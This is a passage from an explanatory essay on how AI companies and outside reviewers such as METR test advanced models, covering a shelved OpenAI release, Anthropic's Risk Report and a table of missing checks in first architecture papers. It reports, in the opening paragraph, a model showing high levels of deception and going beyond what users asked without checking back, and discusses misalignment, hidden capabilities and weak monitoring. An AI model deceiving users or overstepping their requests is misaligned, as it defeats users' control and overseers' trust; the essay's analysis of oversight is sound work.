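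Seventeen months later, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its tests, confirming the decision on 28 September 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users asked without checking back with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI researchers had raised these concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

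The decision is evidence that a company in a release race will not always ship. By its own account, OpenAI had also slowed down earlier in the summer, pausing some of its most advanced training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face and holding back certain larger runs until 28 August while it set stricter security requirements. Its main rival, Anthropic, didn't follow. Days before OpenAI announced a pause, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which noted that both companies were preparing to list on the stock market.

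But the two episodes don't establish a trend, because the 2025 reports covered how long tests took, while the 2026 decision showed what one set of tests led to. Nobody has published the length of testing for both years. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra may also have been easier than it sounds, since OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before. And outsiders hear about models a company shelves much more often than about doubts it overrules.

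### What outside review adds

A company's tests of its own models are weaker evidence because the company wants to pass them. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic bases its case about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) on a chain of claims, including that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that known misalignment is likely to cause little harm. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic disclosed the lapse described in that title in the report itself, so self-reporting can reveal unflattering facts.

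METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, then reviewed the misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

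The reviewers reached the same rating as the company, but for a different reason, and the reason affects how long the rating will hold as new models are released. If a model is safe because of its training, a more capable successor with similar training may be safe too, but that might not be true if the first model is safe because it can't do much harm. Anthropic's report lists a related worry among its limitations, that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. The phone-use study found the same problem on a small scale.

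Access also affected what Jurkovic and colleagues could conclude. They read an internal version of the report, and examples withheld from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or block its publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its feedback.

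METR had more access for its next project, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold already. The public can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Here competition between companies does reduce what outsiders learn, but through secrecy rather than skipped tests. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

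An outside reviewer can also get a document changed. After an earlier review in May 2026, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise its public February report in the way an updated review had anticipated. Few first papers on architectures get this kind of scrutiny. Conference reviewers see what authors choose to submit, which rarely includes training logs or failed runs.

### Reading a first paper

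Even a thorough set of tests can't prove that a model is safe. OpenAI added a warning to this effect to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it, noting that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. With a first paper on a new architecture, the reader often has no safety tests at all and only some of the capability tests. How far a missing check should lower or raise the reader's estimate depends on which one it is:

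| Missing check | What remains unknown | Likely direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Matched baseline | Whether the gain comes from the design or from extra tuning | Flatters, unless the new design got less tuning than the old one |
| Ablation of each part | Which part produced the gain | Flatters the part in the title, while the overall score may be sound |
| Several seeds | Whether the gap is larger than chance | Either, but flatters if the authors kept their best run |
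| Benchmarks fixed in advance | How the design does on tasks the authors left out | Usually flatters |
| Failure analysis | Where the model goes wrong, and whether the cause is easy to fix | Flatters if the mistakes are serious, hides ability if they are easy to fix |
| Outside re-run | Whether the result depends on the authors' own set-up | Usually flatters |
| Safety tests repeated on the new design | Whether refusals, monitors and other safeguards still work | Makes the design look safer than it may be, and leaves ability unmeasured |
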